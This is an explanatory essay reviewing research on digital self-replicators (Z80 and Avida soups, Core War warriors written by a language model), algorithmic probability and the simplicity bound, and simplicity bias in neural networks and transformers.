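A program can also make room for a new function by copying itself with less code. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) fixed every program at 32 bytes, so code for copying had to share that space with code for anything else. They began with 524,288 programs of random bytes for the Z80, an early microprocessor. The system did not copy programs, so they had to evolve the ability to copy themselves.

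The population occupied 32 niches, each with a different polynomial to evaluate, such as *n*² + *n*. In each epoch, the system tested programs on three input numbers. A program that got all three right then interacted with a partner, subject to a time penalty, while one that failed interacted only 30% of the time. During an interaction, the two programs ran as a single 64-byte program, and the first could write a copy of itself over the second. Correct answers therefore helped only programs that could copy themselves, by giving them more chances to do so.

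The first replicators to spread were long chains of instructions that each copied two bytes. These chains filled all 32 bytes of a program, and as they spread they overwrote programs that could evaluate polynomials. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The researchers' standard version needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for other code, and the number of solved tasks rose after these replicators took over.

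Compact copying code also spread in runs without tasks, but more slowly. Even without tasks, it had an advantage because it was more likely to keep working after mutations. To see how much the tasks mattered, the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction and two related ones. Programs then evolved a short copying loop, which took over consistently in runs with tasks but still hadn't fully taken over after ten million epochs in runs without them. Extra chances to copy can't explain the difference, because every program the system selected in the runs without tasks went on to interact.

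The time penalty applied only to programs that had passed the test. Such a program interacted with probability 1 − *Ck*/512, where *k* is the average number of steps it ran during the test, 512 is the most it could run, and *C* sets the severity of the penalty. With *C* at 0.3, a program that ran to the limit interacted 70% of the time, and one that stopped after 50 steps interacted 97% of the time. The researchers tried eight values of *C* from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs at each. Under harsher penalties, programs ran fewer steps, mostly because they halted once they had the answer. Solutions emerged at the same rate regardless of the penalty.

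This contrasts with the evolved programs that slept forever when a fitness function limited their processor use. A Z80 program gained nothing by halting immediately without an answer, because it failed the test and so interacted only 30% of the time. Pressure for efficiency made working programs run in fewer steps and didn't replace them with trivial ones. The penalty could still have been set too high. At a *C* of 0.7, a correct program that used all 512 steps would interact no more often than one that failed.

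In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt during the test but not during interactions. The test put its input number in a particular register, a small storage slot in the processor. That number was nonzero 15 times out of 16, whereas the register always held zero during interactions. A program that halted only when the register was nonzero saved time in the test, where running time was penalised, and could still run long enough to copy itself afterwards. Harsher penalties made such programs more common.

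### One opponent or many

None of this shows whether varied demands produce programs that can handle new situations. A better setting for that question is Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors, and used simulated battles to choose which to keep.

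The first experiment ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96% of the human-written ones, but each could beat or tie only about 28% on average. Most had apparently learned to exploit one opponent and did poorly against others.

The researchers then started 96 lineages, each from a different human-written warrior. In each round, they searched for a new warrior that did well against the earlier ones in its lineage. Over the rounds, the new warriors could beat or tie a growing share of 317 human-written warriors not used in their evolution. One of the best beat 80% of them.

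Separate lineages also came to behave more alike, though their code remained as varied as before. The researchers measured behaviour by how well each warrior did against each of the 317. The convergence was weak and showed up only across many lineages, but it suggests that different programs were approaching a similar general way of playing.

Since the same language model proposed every mutation, its habits might have pushed the lineages in similar directions. But a warrior it wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of the human ones on average, so its habits alone don't explain why later warriors were more general. Accumulated search may explain part of the improvement, because each round started from the earlier champions. A large collection of opponents wasn't essential. Generality increased even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion, so a changing opponent may be enough.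 Keeping more of the old champions did reduce cycles in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, with 77% fewer under the full history than with only the latest champion.

### Does one rule explain these results?

A simple rule is that selection keeps code whose benefits to fitness outweigh its drawbacks. This rule fits both the growth of Avida's genomes and their shrinkage when rewards disappear. It is also compatible with bloat if surplus code doesn't reduce fitness, though it doesn't explain why the surplus accumulates. The rule works badly in populations of ten, where chance can preserve code that selection would otherwise remove.

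A function may also never appear, even if selection would favour it. Zaman and colleagues recount an earlier Avida experiment in which the function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also earned processor time. Without those intermediate rewards, EQU didn't evolve, even though it would have earned a large reward itself. Cicala and colleagues found something similar when they evolved a separate population for each of 32 polynomials, making each population 32 times as large as one niche. These isolated populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, even when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. Connected niches, in which about 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, did much better because solutions to easy polynomials could become starting points for harder ones.

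Good copying code may make new functions harder to evolve. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) compared classes of Avida programs that copied themselves in different ways. The classes best at evolving faster replication were worst at evolving new functions, and vice versa.

Varied demands favour general programs only if the same program has to meet them. Core War warriors faced changing opponents and became more general over time. In the Z80 experiment, the population faced 32 polynomials, but each program only had to evaluate the one in its own niche. Avida's parasites often evolved four or five functions, because each one let them infect more kinds of host. Most hosts kept just one, because every additional function gave parasites another way to infect them.

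A program that meets many demands might use a separate piece of code for each. Gupta and colleagues found that functions shared more code when mutation rates were high and genomes had to stay small. A single instruction was then more likely to serve several functions, and a mutation to such an instruction did more damage. The pressure for compactness that pushed these programs towards shared code also left them with fewer functions.

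## Can simple programs be common before selection acts?

The experiments with Spiegelman's RNA, Ray's ancestor program and the Avida populations all began with a working replicator, so they mostly show what selection does once copying is under way. Simple results can also arise without competition, when simple things turn up first because there are more ways to produce them.

If monkeys hit keys at random and a computer records what they type, every sequence of 1,000 characters is equally likely, so "01" repeated 500 times will almost never appear. That sequence becomes far more likely if the computer runs what they type as a program. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, point out that a one-line instruction to print "01" 500 times takes only 21 keystrokes. On a keyboard with 50 keys, the chance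 of getting those 1,000 digits rises from 1 in 50^1,000 to 1 in 50^21, though it is still tiny. A sequence with no pattern gains almost nothing, because any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole sequence.

### The coding theorem

The algorithmic probability of an output is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces it when coin flips supply the program bit by bit. Each program must mark its own end, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The chance of flipping a particular program of *l* bits is then 2^(−*l*). If the shortest program for an output *x* has K(*x*) bits, the algorithmic probability of *x* is at least 2^(−K(*x*)).

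Longer programs can produce *x* too, and there are infinitely many of them, so the true probability could conceivably be far higher. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that it isn't. His coding theorem is

2^(−K(*x*)) ≤ P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−K(*x*) + *c*),

where *c* is a constant that depends on the computer but not on *x*. An output whose shortest program has 10 bits is therefore about 2^20, or a million, times as probable as one whose shortest program has 30 bits, give or take a constant factor.

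This is hard to apply to RNA or to anything else in a laboratory. No general method can calculate K(*x*), the constant is unknown, and folding RNA is not a universal computer. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, worked out a weaker version for any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. The rule might turn an RNA sequence into a folded shape, for example, or be the parameter–function map of a neural network. Their bound is

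P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K̃(*x*) − *b*).

Here P(*x*) is the chance that a randomly chosen input gives the output *x*, and K̃(*x*) is an estimate of *x*'s description length, usually from a compression algorithm. The constant *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as outputs become more complex, and *b* moves the whole limit up or down. Both depend on the map but not on *x*. A rough value for *a* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest K̃ among them. The default for *b* is zero, though a small sample of outputs usually gives a better value.

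For RNA molecules of 55 nucleotides, Dingle and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.32 and *b* at 3.2. With these values, a shape with a complexity score of 20 has a probability of at most 2^(−9.6), or about 1 in 780. For a score of 50, the limit is 2^(−19.2), or about 1 in 600,000.

### Why the bound works in only one direction

If the map itself is easy to describe, as the rules of RNA folding are, a short program could run every possible input through it and list the outputs with their probabilities. The program could then give shorter labels to more common outputs. Standard coding methods need a label of about log₂(1/P(*x*)) bits, so an output that one input in eight produces gets a label of three bits or slightly more. The program and the label together fully describe the output, so any common output has a short description.

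A simple output can still be rare if the map has no easy way of producing it. A universal computer avoids this because it can run the short program that every simple output has by definition, but more limited systems often can't.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, give an example from World Bank time series. They turned each series into 16 binary digits, writing 1 for a value above the series' average and 0 for one below it. Seven 0s followed by nine 1s was about a thousand times as common as a row of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although both got the same low complexity score. Almost any series that grows steadily produces the first pattern, while the second requires one very low value in the middle of a run of high ones.

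*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) showed that outputs far below the bound also tend to come from unusually simple inputs. This makes sense because few inputs are simple, so an output that only simple inputs can produce will be rare.

Such outputs are numerous, but random inputs seldom produce them. In the RNA map, fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of all sequences, and those shapes lie fairly close to the bound. How well simplicity predicts probability therefore depends on how the outputs are sampled. Alaskandarani and Dingle took pairs of outputs from a very limited kind of computer and guessed that the simpler output in each pair was more probable. They were right 79% of the time when random inputs generated the pairs, and 63% of the time when they sampled the pairs uniformly from all the outputs. Random guessing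 would have been right half the time.

The bound fails if the map is complicated, because the short program in the argument has to contain the map. Dingle and colleagues tested this with a 32-by-32 grid of random plus and minus ones that converted one string of bits into another. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. When they built the grid by repeating and shifting a single row, simple outputs were more common only if that row was very simple.

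Even where a bias toward simplicity exists, the predicted slope can be quite inaccurate. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map*, studied a standard equation from chaos theory with random noise added. They expected the slope *a* to be about 1 but measured values between 0.27 and 0.37, perhaps because they sampled too few of the possible outputs.

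The bound also does not imply that a random input will probably give a simple output. A given simple output may be a thousand times as probable as a given complex one, but if there are a million complex outputs for every simple one, the result will still usually be complex.

### Symmetric proteins and common RNA shapes

In biology, the inputs are genotypes (genetic sequences) and the outputs are phenotypes (the forms those sequences produce). If many more genotypes lead to simple forms than to complex ones, random mutation will produce simple forms more often, whether or not they are better.

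Johnston and colleagues first studied protein complexes, which are clusters of protein molecules that bind to one another. They analysed 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of known structures, and measured each cluster's complexity by the number of different binding surfaces it needs. Among clusters of six units, the most common arrangements needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetric. A symmetric cluster can reuse the same surface, so it takes less genetic information to specify.

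But natural selection might also favour symmetric clusters, perhaps because they work better. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a model in which square tiles stick together into flat shapes called polyominoes. A string of bits specifies which edges stick to which. They evolved populations of these strings and gave every 16-tile shape the same maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and 17 of them have the full fourfold rotational symmetry of a square. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations, more than 200,000 times their share of all 16-tile shapes.

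Selection can explain why the winners had 16 tiles, but not why they were symmetric. Each shape's frequency among the winners closely matched its frequency among 100 million random genomes. Johnston and colleagues call this the "arrival of the frequent". They found similar patterns under other mutation rates and fitness rules, including one that gave each shape a random fitness.

The polyominoes also matched the real protein complexes surprisingly well, though the researchers attributed some of that agreement to chance because the model is so crude. RNA is a more direct test, because software can predict which bases will pair in a real sequence. About three million pairing patterns are possible for molecules of 30 nucleotides, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. A pattern's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences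 at 0.71. For molecules of 100 nucleotides, with the patterns grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92. Random sequences have no history of selection, so the folding rules probably explain much of why some patterns are more common than others in nature.

It is less clear how far this extends. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a simplified model of how bodies develop. It also says that evidence from real development is harder to get, because the data are scarcer and the systems are harder to analyse. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes influence.

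### Looking for replicators blindly

Avida's designers wrote its first replicators by hand because they thought chance would never find one. One standard ancestor has 15 instructions, each drawn from a set of 26. If all 15 had to be right, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) reports a random search for self-replicating programs that tested a billion programs at each of three lengths. A program counted as a replicator if it produced offspring within a time limit and those offspring could also reproduce. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) describes the same search and adds a smaller sample of much longer programs.

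| Length in instructions | Random programs tested | Replicators found | Replicators per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 billion | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 1 billion | 58 | 58 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 106 | 106 |
| 100 | 300 million | 17 | About 57 |

Replicators were much more common than the designers had assumed, because most of a replicator's instructions can be almost anything. Adami and LaBar calculated that getting a 15-instruction replicator by chance is only about as unlikely as getting five specific instructions right.

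Adami and LaBar explain that longer Avida programs did better because they have more room for a working set of instructions. They illustrate this with strings of letters that can "replicate" only if they contain the word "origins". About one in 8 billion seven-letter strings qualifies. An eight-letter string has two places where the word could start, so the odds double. A 1,000-letter string has 994 such places, which improves the odds to about one in 8 million.

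Longer programs are also more likely to contain something harmful, which may be why the rate fell again at 100 instructions. Suppose one of the 26 instructions prevented copying wherever it appeared. A random program of 30 instructions would avoid it 31% of the time, but a program of 100 would avoid it only 2% of the time. The sample at 100 instructions contained only 17 replicators, though, so the fall is a rough estimate.

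The programs most likely to arise by chance are thus simple in the sense that they need few specific instructions, but they are not the shortest. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) checked every possible program of seven instructions and found no replicators. Among all 209 billion programs of eight instructions, they found 914.

The number of replicators found by chance also depends on how often each instruction is drawn. Adami and LaBar counted how often each instruction appeared in their 58 replicators of length 15, then generated another billion programs with instructions in those proportions. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many.

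### A soup with no goal

Avida supplies special instructions for copying and for splitting off a child, which makes a replicator easier to write. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used a sparser language. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and nearly all the rest did nothing. In each round they paired programs at random and ran each pair as a single program, as in the Z80 soup. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, but no fitness function scored them.

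Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers inferred this from a jump in a measure based on how well the whole soup compressed, since a soup full of copies has a lot of repetition.

They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves, not because of lucky starting bytes or mutation. Takeovers were about as frequent when they turned mutation off. If lucky starting bytes were enough, replicators should often have taken over early, but they did so in only 3 of 1,000 runs of 128 rounds. When the researchers planted a hand-written replicator at the start of such runs, it took over 22% of the time.

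Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and no replicators arose. None arose in a modified SUBLEQ with a 25-byte replicator either, although planted replicators spread readily in both versions. These results fit the idea that chance can produce only short replicators, but the languages also differ in other ways.

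### Finding a replicator and spreading it

A takeover needs a replicator to appear and then spread, and the 2024 experiments couldn't show how long each step took. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, published a re-examination with a direct test for replicators. In *BFF*, they ran each program next to random noise, ran its copy next to fresh noise, and continued for five generations. They repeated this chain several times and counted the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes were copied reliably.

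They then compared the soup with a process that generated programs at random and tested them one by one, without letting them interact.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
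| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup did six times better than uniform sampling but worse than every other kind of sampling. If all byte values are equally likely, a 64-byte program has only two or three instructions on average, which is rarely enough to do anything. If half the bytes are instructions, it has about 32. Adding the value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, which a program needs to copy itself onto its neighbour.

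Programs in the soup change which bytes are common by overwriting one another. In the third row, random sampling with that new mixture works better than the soup. This suggests that interaction helps partly by making useful bytes more common, which an experimenter can do more effectively by hand.

Sampling whole new programs changes far more bytes at a time than the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only one byte in 200 at each step, a rate at the low end of what they saw in the soup's various dialects. With the best mixture of bytes, this slow drift still found a replicator after 1.9 million programs, fewer than the soup needed. With uniform bytes it took 950 million, about 190 times as many as the soup.

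Another experiment separated the appearance of replicators from their spread more cleanly. The researchers cancelled any interaction that built a string from too many previously copied pieces. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, so chance can produce the first one. But they no longer took over, because filling a soup with copies takes interaction.

Even when programs interacted, the planted replicator failed to take over in 78% of the seeded 2024 runs. One risk was that a replicator in the second half of a pair could be overwritten before its code ran.

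Chemical equilibrium can also limit selection. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, imagines building blocks that join into either of two mirror-image shapes, each of which helps to form more of its own kind. If the shapes can also fall apart, more copies of the common one do so, and the mixture settles at equal amounts of both. So in a chemical system that can reach equilibrium, faster replicators would generally coexist with slower ones rather than eliminate them. Spiegelman's tubes differed because each transfer added fresh nucleotides and enzyme.

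### What appears and what lasts

The first replicators to appear are often replaced by others. In the Z80 soup of Cicala and colleagues, compact replicators displaced the long copying chains that had spread first. The chains are repetitive and probably arise easily, since even a single link does some copying. But when the researchers changed one, four or eight random bytes in each type, the compact programs were always more likely to keep copying correctly.

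The random Avida replicators show a similar split between the programs that are common at the start and those that win under selection. More of them turned up at 30 instructions than at 15 or 8, but most of those with 15 or 30 instructions couldn't copy themselves exactly, even with mutation switched off, and their offspring were usually shorter. LaBar and colleagues then let the replicators compete on copying speed for 1,000 generations, and most more than doubled their fitness.

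To remove differences in starting commonness, C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 shortest replicators into one population and let them compete. They then traced the most abundant program at the end back to its ancestor. In 200 repeats, the winning ancestors came from a small region of the possible programs.

The polyomino simulations instead made all shapes of the right size equally fit. Among these, the shapes that appeared most often were also the ones that lasted.

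## Do neural networks favour simple functions?

In the polyomino simulations, symmetric shapes took over because random genomes produced them so often. The weights of a neural network resemble a genome in that many settings of them compute the same function, so some functions may be far more common than others before any training.

Such a head start for simple functions could help explain why large networks don't fit their training data in useless ways more often. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled the pictures in a standard image collection. Networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new pictures. With the true labels, the same networks fit the training pictures and also did well on new ones. They could have just memorised the true labels,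 but they learned functions that generalise, meaning that they also work on inputs outside the training data.

### Drawing networks at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how common different functions are in a very small network. The network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passed them through two layers of 40 units, and gave a single output of 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 0s and 1s, one for each combination's output, fully describes a function. The network could produce almost all of the about 3 × 10^38 possible strings.

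The researchers set the weights at random up to 10 billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on how many new patterns appear as one reads along its string of outputs. A string of zeros scores very low, and so does 0101 repeated, which a network produces if it just copies its last input. An irregular string scores high.

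Some functions came up again and again in the 10 billion draws, and all the most common ones had low complexity. If all functions were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have given the same one twice. Drawing the weights from other distributions barely changed the results. A simple formula fit the counts well. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89, and the nth most common 1/n of that. If the formula holds all the way down the list, the most and least common functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can't measure probabilities far below one in 10 billion.

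These results agree with the simplicity bound, an upper limit on an output's probability that falls as the output's complexity rises. But the bound implies only that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones are simple, so it doesn't prove that networks have a bias. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the perceptron, one of the simplest networks, does have one. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero.

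Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, and its first weight is larger in magnitude than its second. If both weights are positive, it outputs 1 for three of the four input pairs. If only the first is positive, it outputs 1 for two. If only the second is positive, it outputs 1 for one, and if both are negative, for none. Random weights make these four cases equally likely, so the number of 1s is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

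The same holds for any number of inputs. With seven, the number of input combinations for which the function outputs 1 can be anything from 0 to 127, and each of these counts has a probability of 1 in 128. Only one function never outputs 1, so it gets all of that probability. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one combination, so they split the same probability between them, and functions that output 1 about half the time split it among many more. Individual lopsided functions, which tend to be easy to describe, are therefore much more common. The researchers also proved that, in infinitely wide networks, this bias grows as layers of ReLU units are added. These units output zero for any negative total and leave positive totals unchanged.

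### Weakening the bias

Random networks could tend to compute simple functions without this bias being the reason that trained networks generalise. A better test is to change the bias and see whether generalisation changes too. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this using networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units.

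Their units used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights in such a network are small, similar inputs give similar outputs. When they are large, a tiny difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated, which physicists call the chaotic regime. The researchers moved the network into this regime by raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8.

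They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 answers, and picking one at random would do no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, the ordinary networks did much better than the chaotic ones. The ordinary networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks usually learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

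The chaotic networks still had a strong bias towards simplicity. The researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as common in them as the average function. But there are so many complex functions that this bias wasn't enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple one. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. The ordinary networks came close to this balance. If the probability halved only with every two extra bits, functions with 60 extra bits of complexity would together be about a billion times as common as the simple ones.

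Large starting weights could also harm training for reasons unrelated to simplicity. To check how much the bias explained, the researchers predicted the results of training without using gradient descent. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that functions of that complexity would get every training example right. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 64 random examples right. The prediction matched the main trends in what training found for both kinds of network.

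Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse on new images when their starting weights were larger. These networks were too big for the same calculation, so the explanation for their results relies on their similarity to the small case.

### Volume or gradient descent?

Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If random sampling predicts what training finds, perhaps training mostly finds the kind of solution that fills the most space. According to the volume hypothesis, settings that fit the training data and generalise well fill much more of this space than settings that fit the data but generalise badly, so training is likely to reach one that generalises well.

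*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) traces the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Chiang and colleagues, who tried a method called Guess & Check. The method draws random weights until the network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

The rival view is that gradient descent itself leads to the good solutions. The simplest example is a linear model with more weights than data. If the only requirement is that two weights add up to 2, then (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) are all solutions. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of any solution. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a proof by Zhang and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent finds the smallest-weight solution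 in linear regression generally. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, because they are not linear.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the Guess & Check comparison and found that trained networks generalised better. They argued that the 2022 experiments had made gradient descent look worse than it is by starting it from poorly chosen weights. But Guess & Check is practical only with tiny datasets. Theirs had at most 32 examples in two classes, and a network that answered at random would match 32 such labels about once in 4 billion draws. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a sampling method from physics and much more data, and their results supported the volume hypothesis.

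Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied three networks, each with 76,000 to 152,000 weights that could only be +1 or −1. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to find out what a typical random solution was like. It moves through the possible weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination but often rejects a move to a more common one, so it reaches settings that ordinary sampling would almost never find. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimate is reliable. The researchers then found the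 most common test accuracy among the settings that got every training image right.

The results for the smallest network were as follows.

| Images | Training examples | Test accuracy, typical random solution | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
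| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in all three networks and on both kinds of image, though it didn't always shrink steadily. In the deeper network, the gap on digits rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Gradient descent was still ahead in every case at 600, by 5 to 14 points. Gradient descent seems to matter most when data are scarce, but 600 images is too few to tell whether the gap would close. Larger tests would be difficult, since the longest of these runs took 645 hours. Ordinary networks, whose weights vary continuously, might also behave differently.

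The experiment measured accuracy on new images, not simplicity, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent adds a further bias toward simple functions or a bias of some other kind. Whether a solution generalises depends on which new data it is tested on, so generalisation can't be a property of a region of weight space alone. Pakman and colleagues think good solutions take up a large volume of weight space because the network is biased toward simple functions and the functions people want it to learn are often simple, so they don't regard volume as a rival explanation to simplicity bias.

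### Simple patterns first

Training has an order, unlike random draws, and networks tend to learn simple patterns early. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues in which networks learned simple patterns before they memorised noise. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, cites a 2019 study by Nakkiran and colleagues in which networks first learned roughly what a linear model would, and kept it as they learned more complex functions.

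In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) saw a similar order in transformers, which most current language models use, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Both learned functions of increasing sensitivity as training went on. A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, and a function that copies one of its inputs has a sensitivity of 1.

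A network that learns simple patterns first can still learn complex ones later, as the networks that memorised random labels did. But learning simple patterns first gives simple functions an advantage, because once one of them fits the data, little error remains to push the weights toward a more complex one. There are exceptions to this order. In some experiments, networks memorise the training data first and learn a general rule only much later, which researchers call grokking.

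### A different architecture, a different bias

The strength of the bias depends on the network's starting weights and its activation function, the function each unit applies to its summed inputs. In Mingard and colleagues' 2025 experiments, larger starting weights greatly weakened the bias with tanh units but hardly affected it with ReLU units. Also in 2025, Teney and colleagues designed activation functions that give networks a bias toward complexity instead.

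Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, asked whether the standard transformer's bias is the best one for a given task. They replaced its main non-linear functions with adjustable curves, tuned the curves for one task, then froze them and trained new transformers from scratch. On four-digit addition and on nested arithmetic, the new transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. But few of the gains carried over to other tasks of this kind, and many tuned versions did worse on them than the standard design. On ordinary text, the improvements were small but transferred better. The standard transformer's bias therefore seems to suit language fairly well but exact calculation rather badly.

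### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. In a *k*-parity task, only *k* of the bits count, and the network has to learn from examples which ones. The rule fits in one sentence, but it is hard to learn piece by piece because, if the bits are random, knowing all but one of the relevant bits lets you predict the answer no better than chance.

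Paren used k-parity to compare a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which each layer feeds the next. About half of the bits in each task were relevant. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight relevant bits from 16, and 705,432 ways to choose eleven from 22.

With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both networks reliably learned 16-bit tasks. They had seen at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, so they must have found the rule and not just memorised answers. With 80,000 examples, the MLP could learn 22-bit tasks, but the transformer got worse. Its test accuracy on 18-bit tasks fell from 76% to 50%, the same as guessing.

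The transformer hadn't memorised the larger training set either, since its accuracy on that set was only 51%. It hadn't trained for long enough, because the more varied data slowed its learning. When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit task perfectly from 80,000 examples, and it could learn 20-bit tasks from 240,000.

When some of the training labels were wrong, the MLP often memorised the errors, whereas the transformer was more likely to recover the underlying rule. But the transformer's accuracy dropped faster as the number of bits rose. Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in the transformer.

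In another test, each example contained five easy features that matched the label 60% of the time and one harder parity feature that always matched it. With unlimited fresh examples, the MLP used the harder feature more successfully than it had with 8,000. The transformer often did worse, and it never learned the hardest versions.

Some of the contrast between the transformer and the MLP may come from how they were set up. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP, and the two used different learning rates and different safeguards against memorisation.

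### When the bias hides the right answer

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network could learn a rule from data with errors in the inputs instead of the labels. They used the rule to compute each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped some of the bits at random before showing the string to the network.

Transformers could learn the original rule from noisy strings when it was parity or a majority vote among an odd number of bits, and they did it better than LSTMs. For these rules, the original rule is also the best way to predict labels from the noisy strings. For most rules, the best predictor is simpler than the rule. Suppose the label is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit one time in five. When all four appear to be 1, the chance that they really were is 0.8^4, or 41%. Even then, the best guess is 0,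 so the best predictor ignores its input and always guesses 0.

Across 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight bits, transformers usually failed to learn the original rule even though they predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible. The training data rewarded a different function, and the transformers learned it, so this result alone doesn't show that simplicity bias was responsible.

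To isolate the bias, the researchers chose a rule for which a much less sensitive function predicted the noisy data about equally well. The transformers converged towards the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the original rule, but only if the term had about the right strength. This is good evidence that the bias can decide between functions that predict the data almost equally well. Where the simpler function predicted the noisy data much better than the original rule, rewarding sensitivity usually didn't help.

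### Simple by which measure?

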